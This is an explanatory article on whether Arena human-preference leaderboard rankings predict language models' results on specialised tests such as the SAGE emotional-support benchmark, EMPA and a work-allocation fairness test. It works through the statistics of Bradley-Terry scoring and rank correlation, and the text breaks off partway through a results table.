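# Do pairwise human-preference leaderboards predict how language models perform on specialised tasks?

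## How preference leaderboards rank models, and how to test what they predict

A large language model is a program that writes answers to requests in ordinary language. Hundreds are available, and the people who build or buy them need a way to tell which is better. One way is a benchmark with an answer key, where every model gets the same questions and a script counts the right answers. This works well for arithmetic and multiple-choice biology but poorly for a task like writing a letter of condolence, because nobody can write an answer key for it. A preference leaderboard uses people's judgement instead. Visitors to a website see two answers to the same request and vote for the one they like better, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking.

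The largest preference leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model. Readers of these announcements may assume that a model people prefer in general conversation will also be good at comforting someone in distress, dividing work fairly, playing a villain or helping a doctor. Researchers have checked this by running the same models through specialised tests, each designed to measure one ability, and comparing the resulting rankings with Arena's. The results range from close agreement to reversal. To interpret them, a reader needs to know what an Arena score measures and how little we can conclude from comparing ten or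 twenty models.

### One vote on Arena

Visitors to Arena type whatever request they like. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the platform in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), wrote that they left out preset prompts to collect a varied set of requests close to real use. Arena's software picks two models, sends the request to both, and shows the answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". A visitor who cannot decide may write a follow-up and read two more answers. The visitor then votes using one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The names of the models appear only after the vote.

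Most of these exchanges are short. The 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, and the answers averaged 269 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps two hundred words. They are a fair sample of how people try out a chatbot, but they provide little evidence of how a model handles an hour's conversation about a bereavement.

Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or its maker. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it while the models were anonymous. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the public scores.

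Visitors do not choose which two models appear. Chiang and colleagues drew closely matched pairs more often than lopsided ones, because it takes more votes to establish which of two similar models is better. A raw win rate therefore means little. A strong model that mostly meets other strong models will win about half its contests, and so will a mediocre model that mostly meets mediocre ones. The ranking has to account for the strength of each model's opponents.

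Arena has also changed which votes it counts. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly drawn models, and that it has counted those votes since 12 May. The requests in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them are about coding. Arena now estimates and removes two biases it found in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Even with these corrections, scores from 2024 and late 2026 are based on somewhat different mixtures of requests, so a researcher comparing a specialised test with Arena should use Arena scores from about the same date.

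### From votes to scores

To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that assigns each competitor one number and predicts the result of any contest from the difference between two numbers. Until late 2023 the site used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which adjust a player's rating after each game. Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the announcement of the switch by the research group then running the site, gave more stable ratings and more precise margins of error as the reasons. Arena kept the chess-style scale. If A and B stand for the two models' scores, then

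P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

With equal scores the exponent is 0, ten to the power 0 is 1, and each model can expect half the votes. Suppose A leads by 72 points. The exponent is −72/400, or −0.18, and 10^−0.18 is about 0.66, so A can expect 1/1.66 of the votes, which is 60%. A lead of 183 points gives an exponent of −0.4575 and a share of about 74%. It takes a lead of 400 points to reach odds of ten to one. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with powers of *e* instead of 10. The model is the same, and one of their units is worth about 174 Arena points.)

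Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Because only differences between scores matter, they can be used to compare language models that have never been paired directly. If A scores 72 points above B, and B scores 72 above C, then A is 144 points above C and should win about 70% of the votes against C.

Arena's headline score gives each model a single number, averaged over whatever visitors happened to ask, so it can't show that a model writes excellent poems but poor spreadsheets. Arena also publishes separate rankings for coding, expert requests and various occupations. The scale also has no fixed zero. Chiang and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so they set one model's coefficient to zero to fix the others. A score of 1,500 is therefore only a position relative to other models.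 If every model became twice as helpful, or twice as dangerous, and voters kept preferring the same ones by the same margins, no score would change. Voters can reject both answers with the "both are bad" button, but that can't lower both models' scores, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

### Margins of error and shared ranks

Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside it. Such intervals should contain the true score about 95 times in 100, and they narrow roughly with the square root of the number of votes. In Arena's text ranking for mid-November 2026, the leading model had a score of 1,526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes. In Arena's table for a smaller set of votes, what appears to be the same model had an interval of ± 25 from 605 votes.

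The second model in the November ranking scored 1,522 ± 5. If the two models' errors are independent, the leader's 4-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, so its true share of votes against the runner-up could be anywhere from 49% to 52%. That range includes 50%, so the lead is too small to establish which model voters prefer.

Arena has shown this uncertainty in two ways. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share a place. By that rule, the top three models in November 2026 would all have ranked first, and the next five would all have ranked third. Arena now gives each model its own place, based on the score alone, and shows beside it a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. These spreads can be wide. In November,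 a model from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot took places 23 and 24, both with 1,485 points. The OpenAI model had nearly 44,000 votes and a spread from 13th to 34th, while the Moonshot model had about 4,000 votes and a spread from 9th to 50th.

Arena counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap. Under this generous definition, the first and fourth models in November were tied because both could have been third, even though their intervals did not overlap.

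### Arena in late 2026

Arena grew out of LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration between five universities: Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on some 50 models. Arena became a company in April 2025, founded by the Berkeley researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, and took its present name in January 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its revenue, above $100 million a year at the current rate, comes from selling evaluations to businesses and to developers of the kinds of models it ranks. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, a practice that *The Leaderboard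 Illusion* criticised.

Arena (2026) puts its audience at more than 10 million people a month and its total at over 82 million votes. That total covers images, video, web pages and much else. The ranking that matters for conversation is the one for text, which on 22 November 2026 held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. (Arena's newer rankings of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, draw on behaviour such as retries and unauthorised actions, and are a different kind of measurement.)

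Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking that day with 1,527 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder each had 1,512, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507. The fifteenth model had 1,493, which by the formula gives the leader an expected 55% of votes against it. OpenAI had no model in the first fifteen. Its best entry had been 23rd a few days earlier, which corresponds to about 44% of votes against the leader. The order within one company's range can be nearly meaningless. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was one point above the company's newer and more expensive Claude Fable 5.2.

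The gaps are much larger further down the list. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305 points, 222 below the leader, which corresponds to about 22% of the votes in a direct contest between the two. Arena's list therefore includes large differences that any user would notice, as well as a group of top models whose order depends on one or two votes in a hundred.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

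The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, written rho. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With n models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, and Σd² is the sum of the squares of those differences. Here is an invented example with five models.

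| Model | Arena score | Place on Arena | Test score | Place on test | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 1 | 71 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1,480 | 2 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1,450 | 3 | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| S | 1,420 | 4 | 52 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 1,380 | 5 | 58 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 0.8. That is high, but five models can be arranged in only 120 orders, and eight of those give 0.8 or more, so shuffling the names at random would do as well about one time in fifteen.

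The choice of models matters as much as their number. Take ten invented models, five strong and five weak:

| Place on Arena | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on test | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Over all ten models, Σd² is 40 and rho is 0.76. Among the five strong models alone, Σd² is 20 and rho is exactly 0, and rho is also 0 among the five weak ones. All of the agreement came from the gap between the groups, so a researcher who tested only the leading models would find none. A correlation falls when the comparison covers only a narrow band of scores, which statisticians call range restriction. Conversely, adding a few old, weak models to the list can raise rho without making the leaderboard any more useful for choosing among the leaders.

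Measurement error also lowers a correlation, especially when the models' abilities are close together. Suppose five models, listed in their Arena order, have true abilities on some test of 70, 68, 66, 64 and 62, so the two rankings agree perfectly. If small errors change the recorded scores to 67, 71, 68, 61 and 65, rho falls from 1 to 0.6. If the true abilities had been 90, 75, 60, 45 and 30, the same errors would not have changed the order, and rho would have stayed at 1.

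A standard formula estimates how much noise in the scores lowers an observed correlation. The reliability of a set of scores is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences between the models. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities. (The formula is exact for the ordinary correlation between scores and close enough for ranks.) For the first fifteen models in Arena's mid-November table, the published scores and intervals imply a reliability of about 0.93, which is high even though the models' scores are close together. Noise in Arena's scores alone would lower a true correlation of 0.60 only to 0.58.

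The specialised test is more likely than Arena to be the less reliable measure. On a test with 100 pass-or-fail questions where models score around 70%, chance alone typically moves each result by 4.6 percentage points. If the models' real abilities typically differ by 5 points, the test's reliability is about 0.54, and a true correlation of 0.60 with Arena would appear as about 0.43. A low rho between Arena and a small test may therefore occur because the test doesn't reliably distinguish the models. Adding questions or repeating runs would reduce this problem.

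A study that compares few models can estimate a correlation only roughly. If it finds a rho of 0.6 with ten models, the approximate 95% confidence interval (using Fisher's transformation with a small correction for ranks) runs from −0.07 to 0.90, which is consistent with no relation or a very strong one. The interval runs from 0.20 to 0.83 with twenty models and from 0.45 to 0.72 with a hundred. Negative results deserve the same caution, because even if two rankings are unrelated, a study of ten models will find a rho above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty.

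These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each model were an independent observation. Models from one company tend to share training methods and much of their style, and of the first fifteen models in Arena's text ranking on 22 November, eight were from Anthropic, four from Google and three from Meta. A study of fifteen such models effectively has considerably fewer than fifteen independent observations.

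### Three questions to ask of a leaderboard

The easiest question is whether Arena separates strong models from weak ones. A rho calculated over a wide range of models helps answer it. In the ten-model example, Arena does separate them, since every model in its top half beat every model in its bottom half on the test. This separation is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it is easy to achieve, because almost any two sensible measures of ability will rank a leading model of 2026 above Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023 that Arena still lists in 393rd place.

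A buyer with a shortlist needs to know whether Arena ranks the leading models in the right order for their task. Only a comparison among those models can show this, and a clear answer is hard to get because there are few of them, their scores fall in a narrow range and the test is noisy. In the same example, Arena did not predict the order of the five leading models at all. The best model on the test was ranked fourth by Arena, and the model Arena ranked second came last of the five. A high rho over all ten models would not have revealed this.

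No correlation can show whether a model is good enough to use. Suppose five models give dangerous advice about medicines in 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9% of conversations, and Arena ranks them in that order. Rho is then 1, but if the clinic can tolerate only one such answer in a thousand, none of the five is fit for use, and the top-ranked model is only the least bad. Rho depends only on the order of the models, and Arena scores measure only the differences between them, so neither measures absolute performance.

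Severe failures, meaning answers or actions bad enough to harm someone, barely affect an Arena score when they are rare. If a model that is otherwise evenly matched with its opponents commits a severe failure in one conversation out of a thousand, and loses the vote every time, its share of votes falls from 50% to 49.95%. That lowers its score by about a third of an Arena point, while the narrowest interval in Arena's November table was ±2. The drop would be even smaller if some voters missed the failure, as someone asking about an unfamiliar medicine may well do.

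## Emotional support: the SAGE test with simulated users

Comforting someone usually takes longer than the one or two turns of a typical Arena exchange. In May 2025, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent published SAGE, a test built around longer conversations, in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays someone with a problem and keeps a running score of how that character feels, while the model under test tries to help. The paper lists each model's Arena score next to its SAGE result, so readers can check how well one predicts the other.

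### How a SAGE conversation works

Each of the 100 simulated users has a script that a language model writes in advance. The model starts from an age, three character traits and three things the person might say to a friend, and expands these into a persona with a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. The background describes what happened to the character, what they have already tried, and which kinds of reply will please or annoy them. Every character's goal is a heart-to-heart talk. Each also has a hidden intention, which is something they want from the conversation but may not reveal.

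Fifteen of the characters want advice that will solve their problem, 13 want deep empathy instead of simple comfort, and 12 want someone to listen while they vent their feelings. Others want praise for something they did, an explanation of other people's behaviour, a balanced analysis, or help in learning from what happened. The remaining 11 believe they did nothing wrong and want the other person to agree. These are kinds of support that friends and relatives give one another, and Zhang and colleagues left out professional counselling.

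The model under test doesn't see the script and is told only to be an emotionally intelligent conversation partner. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, plays the user unless stated otherwise. After each reply, the model playing the user assesses what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the character would react. It then raises or lowers an emotion score by up to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score. The character says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls below 10. The final emotion score is the tested model's result for that conversation, and its SAGE score is the average over all 100 conversations.

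Zhang and colleagues print four models' answers to the same opening message. The character, a collector whose emotion score starts at 40, has been going to a lot of events and feels that something is missing. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered briefly that the heart may be looking for a deeper connection, and asked which piece was missing. The score rose by 10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then first on Arena, compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge and listed possible causes. The score fell by 10, and the character complained that the analogy sounded impressive but wasn't enough. OpenAI's o3 sorted the problem into four "gaps" and prescribed exercises, which raised the score by 5. DeepSeek-R1 made a playful suggestion, which lowered it by 5. A character who starts at 40 needs at least six good replies to reach 100, so a model can't do well with a single warm reply.

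### The claim that the two abilities are unrelated

Zhang and colleagues found that their ranking differed markedly from Arena's, "confirming that social cognition is orthogonal to generic helpfulness". Their example is GPT-4.1, which ranked ninth on Arena and second on SAGE. One example cannot establish that the two are unrelated, but their results for all 18 models allow a direct test, since unrelated rankings would have a correlation near 0. The table below lists the models in Arena order, with ranks counted among these 18 only. The last column shows how many conversations ended with an emotion score below 10.

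| Model | Arena score | Arena place | SAGE score | SAGE place | Ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,439 | 1 | 62.9 | 4 | 25 |
| o3 | 1,418 | 2 | 62.7 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1,408 | 3 | 79.9 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1,398 | 4 | 62.7 | 6 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 1,393 | 5 | 65.9 | 3 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 1,380 | 6 | 62.3 | 7 | 23 |
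| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 1,373 | 7 | 54.4 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,363 | 8 | 68.2 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,358 | 9 | 53.7 | 11 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,354 | 10 | 32.9 | 15 | 45 |
| o4-mini | 1,351 | 11 | 35.9 | 13 | 48 |
| o1 | 1,350 | 12 | 29.0 | 17 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 1,318 | 13 | 37.6 | 12 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1,301 | 14 | 61.3 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,292 | 15 | 54.8 | 9 | 24 |
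| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1,265 | 16 | 31.8 | 16 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,257 | 17 | 19.1 | 18 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,256 | 18 | 33.3 | 14 | 47 |

The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 224, so rho is 1 − (6 × 224)/(18 × 323), or 0.77. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.91. Over this range of models, emotional support as SAGE measures it is strongly related to general preference, and the claim that the two are unrelated is wrong.

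Four pairs of models in the same table differ only in their release date or in whether the model reasons at length before answering: the two versions of GPT-4o, the two of DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with and without "thinking". In all four pairs, the model with the higher Arena score also has the higher SAGE score. Four pairs is a small sample, but if the two scores were unrelated, we'd expect them to rank the models in opposite orders in about two of the pairs.

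Zhang and colleagues also write that SAGE exposes gaps of up to fourfold between leading and older models, and that Arena doesn't reflect these gaps. The largest gap is between the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 79.9, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 19.1. On Arena those two models were 151 points apart, so GPT-4o could expect about 70% of the votes against Qwen. Arena does show the gap, which looks smaller there only because Arena's scale has no fixed zero and ratios between its scores are therefore meaningless.

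### Choosing among the leading models

The correlation depends heavily on which models are included. Zhang and colleagues tested leading Arena models available through an API, and added the older and smaller ones from their validation experiments. The paper's front page shows only 11 models, with Arena scores from 1,351 to 1,439. Rho is 0.68 among these 11 and 0.19 among the eight models with the highest Arena scores. Range restriction should lower the correlation somewhat, since the first of the eight is only 76 Arena points above the last and would win about 61% of votes against it.

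Arena would have been good for drawing up a shortlist in the spring of 2025. Its top eight models averaged 64.9 on SAGE, and the other ten averaged 38.9. Only two models outside the top eight, the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored higher on SAGE than the lowest-scoring model in it.

Picking the winner from that shortlist by its Arena score would not have worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Arena leader, scored 62.9 on SAGE, slightly less than a buyer could expect from drawing one of the eight names out of a hat. The best model of the eight, GPT-4o, scored 17 points more. A buyer who cared most about avoiding bad endings would have done worse still with Arena's first choice, because 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's conversations ended with the character giving up, the most of any model in the eight. Rho between Arena score and having few such endings is −0.08 in this group. (A conversation that ends below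 10 is a disappointing one. It need not involve a severe failure.)

But a rho of 0.19 from eight models is a weak basis for a general rule. Its confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.80, which includes the value for the whole table. Leaving out GPT-4.1 alone raises rho to about 0.6. Small changes in score could also lower it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4.5 Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash with thinking all scored between 62.3 and 62.9, and they come in the same order on both lists. If their scores had put them in the reverse order, rho would have been −0.21.

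Differences of that size are too small to rank models on SAGE. Its conversations tend to end very well or very badly, and a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that chance moves a leading model's average by 3 or 4 points. GPT-4o's lead of almost 12 points over the runner-up is probably not due to chance. But the seven models from second to eighth place are within 7 points of each other, so their order is uncertain. That includes GPT-4.1's second place, the paper's main example of disagreement with Arena.

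### The models that Arena misjudged

GPT-4.1 and both modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each ranked six places higher on SAGE than on Arena, while OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each ranked five places lower. The clearest contrast is between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. In Arena, o1 would be expected to win about 57% of votes against Claude. On SAGE, o1 scored 29.0 and Claude 61.3. The character gave up on o1 in 51 of 100 conversations, compared with 19 for Claude, a difference far too large to be chance.

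One explanation, though only a partial one, is that a style that works for ordinary requests works badly for someone who wants to be heard. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro place the leading models on a chart according to how they helped. It put GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and itself on the empathetic side, and o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the problem-solving side. This fits some of the results, but Gemini 2.0 Flash with thinking was also on the problem-solving side and scored 62.3, almost twice as much as the same model without thinking.

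Language may be another part of the explanation. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes SAGE as a Chinese-language benchmark, although the examples in the Tencent paper are in English. If the tests are run in Chinese, a model that is weaker in Chinese could lose points for reasons that have little to do with empathy. Arena's overall score isn't limited to Chinese requests. Comparing SAGE with an Arena ranking for Chinese alone would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues used the general ranking.

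SAGE and Arena both rate the March 2025 version of GPT-4o well above the August 2024 version. On SAGE, the newer version scored 79.9 and the older one 31.8, the largest gap between any two versions of a model in the table. Arena lists them separately, with the newer one 143 points higher, and the formula gives it about 70% of the votes between the two. Both are called GPT-4o, so either list will mislead anyone who relies on a model's name without its date.

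### How far the simulated user has been checked

All of these comparisons depend on SAGE measuring emotional support. Zhang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that it does, most of it from language models.

The most prominent piece of evidence uses the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships, especially between counsellors and clients. The client normally fills it in, but here DeepSeek-V3 read the private thoughts it had written for the simulated user and rated how far the character would agree with 12 statements, such as that the other person usually understands how they feel. Across ten models, these ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the emotion scores. However, DeepSeek-V3 produced both sets of numbers, and it wrote the thoughts in the same step as it decided how much to change the emotion score. A high correlation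 is what we'd expect if the model is consistent with itself, and it doesn't show whether a person would have felt understood.

In a second, slightly more independent check, DeepSeek-V3 rated the conversations for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection without access to the private thoughts, and the correlation was 0.79. The rater was still the same model, though, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the criteria.

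The researchers also replaced DeepSeek-V3 with other models as the simulated user. Rankings from four simulated users agreed with one another, with rho between 0.84 and 0.94. (An appendix puts every value above 0.91, but the main table has two below that.) So the ranking doesn't depend on one model's quirks, although all four may share the same ones. The scores themselves do depend on which model plays the user. The average was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o, which was more easily satisfied with phrases like "Everything will be fine!" A SAGE score of 63 therefore doesn't mean that a model comforts 63% of people, or that a typical person would end up 63% content.

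Even the agreement on rankings is weak evidence about the leading models, because the validation experiments used ten models spread widely in ability. Only one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, is in Arena's top eight. The March version of GPT-4o, which ranked first on SAGE, was not one of the ten. With a different simulated user, another model might rank first.

People were involved only at the end, when four annotators looked at 100 points in the conversations and judged whether the character's mood should go up or down. They had the same information as the simulated user. On average, they agreed with SAGE 85% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78.5%). They also found 89.5% of the simulated reactions reasonable. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek-V3 follows its script believably. But the annotators were readers who knew the character's hidden intention.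 Nobody asked people in distress to talk to the 18 models and report whether they felt better. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) uses the term "simulator gap" for the possibility that a language model's emotion scores differ from what people would feel.

A model can also raise its emotion score by agreeing with the 11 characters who want to hear that they were not at fault. If one of them had treated a friend badly, a model that tactfully said so would probably lose points, even though it might be giving better support. The scoring instructions do not cover whether the advice is sound or safe, and a reply counts against a model only if the character, as scripted, would dislike it.

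### Later SAGE results, and models trained to do well on it

SAGE rankings changed quickly. By 9 June 2025 a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place with 82.4, nearly 20 points above the March version, and GPT-4o was second with an unchanged 79.9. These figures come from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another Tencent paper with several of the same authors. *RLVER* used the SAGE simulator to train a model as well as to test it. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, talked to simulated users in 500 scenarios and was rewarded for high emotion scores at the end. Its SAGE score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, almost level with GPT-4o, while its results in mathematics and programming hardly changed.

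That training result supports the claim of independence better than anything in the original ranking, because it shows that a developer can raise a SAGE score a great deal without making a model more capable in general, although the two abilities tend to rise together among companies' general-purpose models.

DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the test, so some of the small model's gain may be specific to how DeepSeek-V3 responds in that role. With a more reserved simulated user, the trained model scored 59.6. In everyday chat it scored 62.1, up from 37.8 before training, so part of the improvement carried over. But o3, which scored 16 points lower than the trained model on emotional support, scored 21 points higher in chat. If developers begin to train on SAGE, a high score will be weaker evidence of how a model treats people.

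The most recent scores come from *ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, May 2026), which ran six newer models on SAGE's 100 characters. Qwen3.6-Plus, made by Alibaba, where most of the paper's researchers work, led with 66.4. It was followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 58.2, GPT-5.4 with 56.9 and Gemini 3.1 Flash with 56.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far behind with 29.7. Zhu and colleagues ran the models inside a software framework for agents, which the Tencent researchers had not used, so these scores don't show that models became less empathetic after 2025. *ESC-Skills* did not compare its results with Arena.

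The paper compares the SAGE scores with another measure of emotional support. This measure is how often each model chose the same kind of response, such as a question or a reassurance, as the human supporter in recorded conversations between people. Qwen3.6-Plus, first on SAGE, came last on this measure with 11.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 21.2%. Across the six models, rho between the two measures is only 0.09. That figure is very rough with so few models, but it suggests that being good at emotional support may not be a single ability, so whether a leaderboard predicts it may depend on the test.

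A model's instructions also affect its score. When Zhu and colleagues used SAGE to refine written guidance and then gave it to the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost 13 points and Qwen3.6-Plus nearly 6, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than one. A support service would write its own instructions, and the models might then rank differently than they do without guidance.

### EMPA: scoring the whole conversation

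*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect models that keep a person calm without helping them. Like SAGE, it uses simulated users, but its scenarios are derived from real conversations. The researchers, at Sun Yat-sen University and the company Nature Select, chose 30 scenarios, most of them hard. Half of the users reject generic comfort.

EMPA also gives the jobs of playing the user and judging the conversation to separate agents. The judge describes the user's state with three numbers, which stand for how much the user still lacks in being understood, in having their feelings shared, and in finding the motivation to act. It then marks the model's replies up or down on each of the three, and must quote the words that justify each mark. What counts is whether a reply moves the user in the direction they need. If **P** is the user's current state and **v** the marks for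 a reply, the progress it makes is

ΔE = **v** · (−**P** / |**P**|)

Suppose a user's state is (−3, −12, −4), so their main need is emotional. The length |**P**| is 13. A reply that puts an unspoken feeling into words earns 3 marks on the second number, and its progress is 3 × 12/13, or about 2.8. Another reply earns 3 marks on the first number for offering a new way of looking at the problem, but loses 2 on the second because its tone is hollow. Its progress is (3 × 3 − 2 × 12)/13, or about −1.2, which means it leaves this user worse off overall.

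The final score combines how far the user progressed, how directly, and how steadily. Claude Opus 4.6 led the 16 models in the table with 107.2 (scores can exceed 100), ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 99.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro with 97.6. Users progressed about as far with ByteDance's Seed 2.0 as with Gemini 3 Pro, but Seed's efficiency score was 60 against Gemini's 104 because it kept repeating reassurance before moving on. Someone voting on Arena after one or two turns would see only the first reassurance, which might be good.

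To test whether the EMPA score measures substance rather than show, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues replaced 98 replies with flattering or formulaic ones. The score fell in 82% of cases. This is a useful check that SAGE lacks. However, they don't compare EMPA with Arena, so it adds no new correlation. EMPA also doesn't resolve the puzzle of GPT-4o, one version of which came first on SAGE and the other nearly last. GPT-4o is twelfth in EMPA's table with 33.7, but the table gives no date for the model, so we can't tell which version it is.

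EMPA also lacks confirmation from human raters. In a pilot study, annotators read a character's story and rated each reply as if they were that person. They disagreed too much for their ratings to serve as a standard, partly because they couldn't imagine being an elite climber or having a rare disease.

*AttuneBench* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using annotations from the people who held the conversations. Models must infer what each person felt and which reply that person preferred. The test measures how well models recognise feelings more than how well they comfort people. On AttuneBench's *Leaderboard*, 11 models score between 50.1 and 54.3 out of 100. Qwen2.5 72B, which came last on SAGE, is seventh, ahead of GPT-5.4.

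## Sharing out work fairly: the Social Welfare Function test

On SAGE, models with higher Arena scores generally did better. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tencent, Shandong University and Leiden University, put 20 language models in charge of handing out paid work. It scored them with a social welfare function, a formula economists use to combine how everyone in a society fares into one number, so that different ways of dividing things can be compared. On this test, the models that people preferred on Arena tended to score lower.

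### How the test works

The model under test plays the mayor of a small town and manages a team of 12 smaller language models. It must assign every task to a team member and can't answer any itself. The tasks are mathematics problems and factual questions that require evidence from several places. Members earn a commission for each task they receive, even if they fail it. When a member fails, the mayor can give the task to someone else, up to a limit. The test has 63 cases, each with 50 tasks and about 100 rounds.

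Shi and colleagues grouped the tasks so that the same members tend to do well throughout a case. A mayor who spreads the work around leaves nobody without income but gets less done than one who keeps choosing those members. The mayor's instructions are to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", with no weights given for the two goals. After each round the mayor sees every member's record, the team's overall return and a measure of inequality.

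That measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If n members have received x₁ to xₙ tasks, then

Gini = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean of x)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of members. It is 0 when everyone has the same number of tasks, and it approaches 1 when one member of a large group has them all. Fairness in this test is 1 − Gini.

Efficiency is the return on investment, or the reward for solved tasks divided by the cost of all attempts. The cost of an attempt is the length of the member's answer divided by the speed at which that member's model produces text, which makes it roughly a number of seconds. The definition in the paper gives 1 point for a solved task, but the feedback shown to the mayors gives 100, and only the larger figure fits the size of the published results. The final score is

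SWF score = (1 − Gini) × return

Here is an invented example with 12 tasks and four members.

| Tasks per member | Gini | Fairness | Solved | Cost | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| 6, 4, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 9 | 15 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 10 | 8 | 125 | 31.25 |

In the second row, the six pairs of members differ by 2, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 0 tasks, which add up to 18. Counting each pair in both directions gives 36. The mean is 3 tasks, so the Gini coefficient is 36/(2 × 16 × 3), or 0.375.

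Fairness scores are easier to picture as a number of people. If a mayor splits the work equally among k of the 12 members and gives the others none, fairness is k/12. A score of 0.25 therefore represents the same inequality as splitting all the work equally among three members, and 0.5 the same as splitting it among six.

### The ranking and its correlation with Arena

The table lists the 20 models in Arena order.

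| Model | Arena score | SWF score | SWF place | Fairness | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,455 | 18.66 | 19 | 0.444 | 46.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,451 | 24.20 | 13 | 0.525 | 48.20 |
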